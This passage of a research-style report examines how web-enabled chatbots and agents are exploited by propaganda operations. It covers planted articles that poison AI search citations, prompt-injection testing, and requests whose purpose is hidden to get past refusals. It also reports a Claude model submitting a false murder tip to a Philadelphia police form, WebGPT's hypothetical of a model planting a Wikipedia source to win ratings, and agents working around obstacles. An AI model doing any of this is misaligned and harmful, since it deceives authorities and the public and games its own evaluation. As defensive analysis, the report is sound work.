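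The researchers also planted articles expressing an opinion on a subject that people had already written about widely. Only three services cited them. From the day a service first cited the planted articles, it cited them in 62.9% of its answers about the invented concept and 18.8% of its answers about the familiar subject, which fits the data-void explanation. But the rate for an invented product was only 36.4%, although nobody had written about it before. This may be because the product had to compete with many real ones for recommendations.

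Chatbots sometimes cited an article without using it in the answer. To check for this, the researchers planted distinctive phrases and numbers in their posts. After first citing the articles on the invented concept, Grok cited them in 93.7% of its answers and repeated a planted detail in 53.3%. Perplexity cited them in 37.1% and repeated no planted details.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. On an ordinary self-hosted blog, 40 posts produced no citations within a week. This suggests that the Pravda network, which has built hundreds of its own sites, might influence chatbots more efficiently by posting on sites they already cite. Posting is also cheap. For $14, a marketing company placed 13 posts about a made-up research topic on five sites in 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the method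 can work but not how often.

### What a propagandist gains from a citation

A planted page can weaken the main protection that the checking hypothesis predicts. If a claim is new and the only pages about it are the propagandist's own, a search like the one Khan and colleagues' system runs would appear to confirm it. That system's filter for unreliable sites might not catch a recent post on a well-known platform. Claude's answer to the malicious prompt about Le Point shows what can happen in a public chatbot, though it is only one case.

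A reader who would distrust an unfamiliar website may accept the same claim from a chatbot, especially if the chatbot doesn't explain who runs the site. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about American elections. Seven chatbots cited partisan sites that pose as local news in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. What these sites publish is not necessarily false, but a foreign propaganda site disguised as a local newspaper would also benefit if chatbots cited it without saying who runs it.

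Some readers may follow a chatbot's link to a source and find more propaganda there. When Marchl and colleagues asked about Ukrainians who had died while fleeing the draft, Claude linked to an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article's figure for those deaths was accurate when RT published it, but the article also made a false claim about Ukrainian military losses, which the researchers had not asked about.

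Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state outlets have cited chatbot answers to support claims that had little other evidence. A falsehood from a propaganda site can thus pass through a Western company's chatbot and return to the propagandist as apparently independent confirmation.

Researchers don't know how many people see these answers, because conversations with chatbots are private. Alyukov and colleagues think few ordinary users do, since a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. They also warn that Russian campaigns exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and that alarming reports can help them do so. They suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on what people ask, which could make the scale clearer.

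## Red-team reports and documented propaganda operations

AI companies can see what people ask their chatbots, and they publish a little of it. System cards describe how a company tested a product before release, and threat reports describe accounts it has banned for misuse. In the real operations OpenAI has described, the operators mostly seem to have brought their own articles or stories and used ChatGPT to write, polish or promote them. Web access could have saved them work, but few seem to have needed it. OpenAI's tests of its web-enabled products provide little evidence on whether web access makes those products better at propaganda.

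### The concerns OpenAI raised in 2021

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions with a text-based browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported that it made false statements less often than GPT-3. They still worried that people would rely on it too much, because its answers seemed "more authoritative, partly because of the use of citations". This concern is an early form of the credibility hypothesis, though they had honest users in mind.

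Nakano and colleagues also saw a problem in WebGPT's training. Raters judged how well its references supported each claim, because that is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. This rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even if other evidence points the other way. They saw early signs of such cherry-picking in WebGPT, which usually accepted whatever a question assumed. One remedy they suggested was to train models to look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

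*WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback* describes a model that was very unlikely to do any damage online, in the paper's assessment, because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. If the model could fill in forms, the paper says, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and training would then reinforce this behavior. The paper argues that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

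In the Wikipedia example, the model plants a source to get a better rating, though no user has asked it to deceive anyone. Browsing agents can now fill in forms, so the example is no longer far-fetched.

### How OpenAI tested deep research

In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of its deep research agent as Medium on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. Medium was the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed a release.

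The rating drew on three tests. ChangeMyView had the agent argue against a stated opinion and compared its arguments with ones written by people. In MakeMePay, the agent tried to get GPT-4o to donate money in a simulated game, and in MakeMeSay it tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a particular word. The last two measure manipulation of another model, and none of the three involves writing a false article. OpenAI says it tried various settings in its risk tests, including with and without browsing, but it doesn't say which it used for the persuasion tests.

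OpenAI's main reassurance was that deep research was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had low usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably prefer a faster and cheaper model. This is a good argument when the campaign consists of large numbers of social media comments, but a weaker one when it consists of articles. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026 placed nearly 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month, a rate that a slow agent could easily match.

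OpenAI had its own doubts about the tests. It wrote that real persuasion also depends on how people personalise and distribute a message, and that the operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. When it revised its safety framework in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks.

OpenAI also hired outside testers. Their main subjects were personal information, disallowed content and several kinds of dangerous or regulated advice, and OpenAI doesn't list influence operations among them. In one exercise, the testers tried to get risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, from deep research and other models. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini in 45%. All the models had browsing switched on, so these results don't show what browsing changed.

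One tester used deep research to identify the social media channels of a group known for promoting violence, a task that depended on web access. A propagandist might use the same ability to find receptive audiences, which has nothing to do with citations.

Before release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse political persuasion tasks, began monitoring for persuasion, and added targeted investigations of suspected influence operations. The refusals should stop someone who asks openly for political propaganda, but they would do much less to stop a user who asks for a neutral report with sources and adds the slant later.

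OpenAI also tested planted pages, but only ones that contain instructions, such as text telling the model to recommend a certain website. These attacks are called prompt injections. After safety training, text-based ones succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases. A page that only makes a false claim is a different problem, because it contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Zhu and colleagues found that a single page of this kind misled research agents in more than half of their reports.

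### How OpenAI tested an agent that can act

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research with OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), human red-teaming focused on biological risk and prompt injection.

The result closest to a test of propaganda comes from StrongReject, which tests models on harmful requests combined with known tricks for getting around safeguards. ChatGPT agent, which always has web access, avoided unsafe answers to requests for abuse, disinformation and hate 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the earlier model o3. But OpenAI doesn't report disinformation separately from abuse and hate, and a propagandist who hides the purpose of a request doesn't need such tricks.

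The biology tests were more informative about web access. SecureBio, an outside organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5. The two performed about equally on tasks that gained little from combining many sources. SecureBio also found that the agent gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

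This compared two products, not one model with and without the web. Still, it comes closer to showing what a malicious user gains from retrieval than anything OpenAI reported about persuasion. Testers could run a similar comparison for propaganda by having people write false articles with each system and then checking the sources.

OpenAI's main safeguard on actions was to make the agent ask the user for confirmation. The agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in 99.9% of cases before sending high-stakes messages. Asking for confirmation protects users from the agent's mistakes, but a propagandist who wants to post a false comment will confirm it.

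The agent also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email accounts, which paused it if the user looked away. That might slow down a person running dozens of accounts, if it covered the sites where they post.

### Red-teaming by outsiders

In October 2023 the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, tested disinformation more directly by having 40 postgraduates try to get language models to produce scientific disinformation. The results included false claims and misleading uses of genuine content. Someone trained in a subject may already know which genuine findings are easy to misuse. Web access might let more people write this kind of text, for example by letting those without such training search for these findings. *Anecdoctoring*, a 2025 paper, describes a way to build red-team prompts from real claims that fact-checkers have examined.

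Red-teamers can show that a model will produce something harmful, but they are usually trying to make it fail. Records of real operations are a better guide to what propagandists actually do.

### A site that rewrote real news

The best-documented case is DCWeekly.org, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet until BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after its operators started using a language model to rewrite real news. The site's output doubled after the change and its articles remained as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*.

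Other news outlets had already written the source material, so web access would save the operators only the small step of copying articles into a prompt.

The comparison is between two periods at one site, so some of the increase could come from other changes, such as more staff or a larger budget. Doubling the number of articles also doesn't mean doubling the number of readers. The persuasion result shows that rewriting by a model did not make the site's articles less persuasive, but it doesn't show whether articles based on real news persuade people better than invented ones.

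*Infektion Evolution* (2023) links the wider campaign to at least twelve wholly fabricated stories. The report calls the method narrative laundering, in which propagandists place a false story with an obscure source and then pass it through other outlets until its origin is hard to see. The KGB used the same method in Operation Denver, its campaign to blame the United States for AIDS. Video platforms now make the first step easier, because viewers can learn very little about where a clip came from.

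The rewritten news probably helped disguise the fabricated stories. A visitor to DCWeekly would have found thousands of articles on real events, which makes a site look like a working newspaper. A fact-checker who sampled those articles at random might find many true claims. Studies that score one article at a time, as VEX-Bench does, can't capture this effect, because the real information and the lie are in different articles.

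### A think tank stocked with other people's research

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt to appear credible. In August 2026 the company announced it had banned ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers.

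The institute's website listed thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the site attributed it to an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site published the copied research alongside reports based on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries.

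ChatGPT wrote none of the articles. The operators had found real scholarship themselves and only needed to copy it. They mainly used ChatGPT for social media posts advertising the site and for replies to real people on Substack, a newsletter platform.

More use of a language model might have made the operation harder to expose. Anyone can find the source of a copied article by searching for one of its sentences, but this wouldn't work if the article had been thoroughly rewritten. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the usual nickname for that coalition, and OpenAI concluded that the phrase came from a poor machine translation. A current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

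But using ChatGPT also exposed the operators. OpenAI's investigators traced the promotional posts back to the website. A propagandist who relies on a commercial model for research leaves a similar trail.

The campaign had little success. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads. Most posts had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute has disputed the press coverage but did not answer UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

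### Faked leaks and invented journalists

OpenAI reported two more operations on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, which Russian operators ran in Latin America. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, but its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and these employees produced original research that made up much of what the center published.

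The accounts' operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. However, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

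These documents, like the invented leaks that Wan and colleagues gave to models, had no public original for a reader to compare them with. Web access could still help a forger get an official's title or a ministry's address right. Antoniuk doesn't report where the operators got such details.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used them to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized, though one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles, which they had apparently already drafted, and to write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few views or replies.

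OpenAI's account establishes that the authors were fake, but not that the articles were false. An article by an invented journalist could consist entirely of accurate claims chosen to favour Iran. Checking those claims would find no errors, though a video call with the author might have ended the scheme.

These operators got their credibility more from editors than from citations. According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. Search might matter to such campaigns in a way that experiments with ordinary readers would miss, because an editor is more likely than a reader to open the links in a submission. That is speculation, though, and OpenAI was struck by how closely both operations "resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

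### Who found the source material

Some earlier cases are more varied. Michigan Public (2024) reported on two large networks that used OpenAI's tools. Doppelganger, which the US Treasury has linked to the Kremlin, used the tools to translate its articles from Russian and turn them into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, a pro-China network, used them to research news and current events, among other tasks.

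OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that posted against building data centers in the United States, claiming in comments and images that they were raising families' electricity bills. Americans were already debating the issue, so the operators had plenty of material without inventing an event. OpenAI found no meaningful spread to real audiences. Operators in the June cases also asked ChatGPT for public information about a Chinese dissident and for attacks on him, but it refused to write the attacks.

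| Operation | What the language model did | Where the source material came from |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger, 2024 | Translated articles and turned them into posts | The operators |
| Spamouflage, 2024 | Researched news, analysed posts and fixed code | Partly the model |
| DCWeekly, exposed in 2023 | Rewrote news articles | Other news outlets |
| Data center campaign, 2026 | Wrote comments and made images | Unclear |
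| Attacks on a dissident, 2026 | Received a request for public information, and refused to write the attacks | The operators tried to get it from the model |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Wrote promotional posts | The operators, who copied published research |
| Social Research Center, 2026 | Wrote fake leaks, audio scripts and internal reports | Local employees for the research, unclear for the fake leaks |
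| Invented Iranian journalists, 2026 | Improved articles and wrote pitches | Apparently the operators |

Only Spamouflage and the operators targeting the dissident are known to have asked a model to find information. The model may have answered from memory in both cases rather than searching the web.

The dissident case also shows that a model is more likely to refuse to write an attack on a person than to refuse to research him. It has little reason to decline a request for public information, which looks ordinary, whereas a request for an attack is much easier to recognise. If the model does the research and then refuses to write, the operator can take the research to another model or write the attack by hand.

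A similar distinction appears in a case that OpenAI published in February 2026. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which is a routine office task even when the reports describe a smear campaign.

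In most of these cases, web access would have saved the operators labour rather than given them a new ability. Saving labour can still matter a great deal. DCWeekly's operators could presumably rewrite news before they had a language model, but they doubled their output with one. The Social Research Center recruited people to do research, and a deep research agent could do some of that work without the risk of an employee becoming suspicious and talking to a journalist. An agent couldn't do all of the work, because local employees can meet people and collect information that isn't online.

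DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that the campaigns' effect on public opinion remains in question.

### A false tip that nobody requested

On July 18, 2026, a model with web access submitted false information to a police force, although no user had asked it to deceive anyone. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a real murder.

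The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. In a statement, they pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

This is close to what Nakano and colleagues imagined in 2021, when they wrote that a model with access to forms might edit Wikipedia. In both cases the model uses a real website to complete its task and leaves false information behind. The web gave the model details of a real crime and a way to send the authorities a false statement about it. A model without web access might have invented the same tip, but the tip would have stayed in a test log.

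Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives the results of a wider review. One of its four categories is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. The company said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training to make this less likely. The police tip doesn't fit that description very well, because nothing seems to have been in Claude's way. When a page consists of a form, filling it in is an obvious example of a task for that page.

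One incident can't show how often this happens, and it shouldn't count as propaganda, since nobody was trying to influence opinion. But police forces, newsrooms and others who receive information through online forms can no longer assume that a false report comes from a person with a reason to lie.

### What published cases leave out

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and October 2025. That total includes scams and hacking as well as influence operations. It does not show how many networks the company missed, or found and decided not to describe.

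OpenAI can only see how people use its own models. It says its models did not write the Burke Institute's articles, but it can't rule out that another company's model helped with some of them. Operators can also run an open model on their own computers, where no company sees their requests. Those with the most to hide have a good reason to do this, so careless operators may be overrepresented in the published cases.

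Threat reports may also greatly understate how often operators use models for web research. Investigators are likely to notice a batch of political comments, or an instruction to hide that the writer is Russian. They are much less likely to notice somebody asking for recent news about Bolivia, because thousands of honest users ask similar questions. OpenAI presumably has records of which banned accounts used search, but it didn't state in its August report whether the Burke Institute's promoters did.

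Companies also have reasons to prefer publishing certain findings. Reporting that a model refused a request makes the product look safe, and reporting that a campaign had a limited audience makes the damage look small. On the other hand, exposing an elaborate foreign plot shows that a company's investigators are skilled. OpenAI made its own assessment of the Burke Institute campaign's reach, but the Breakout Scale is public and other researchers can apply it to the posts that are still online.

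The operators' own claims need even more caution, because people tend to exaggerate when they report to their bosses. OpenAI learned about the October operations partly from reports that operators used ChatGPT to write for their superiors. In these reports, the operators took credit for getting false stories into news outlets and, in one case, for provoking a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns they mentioned.
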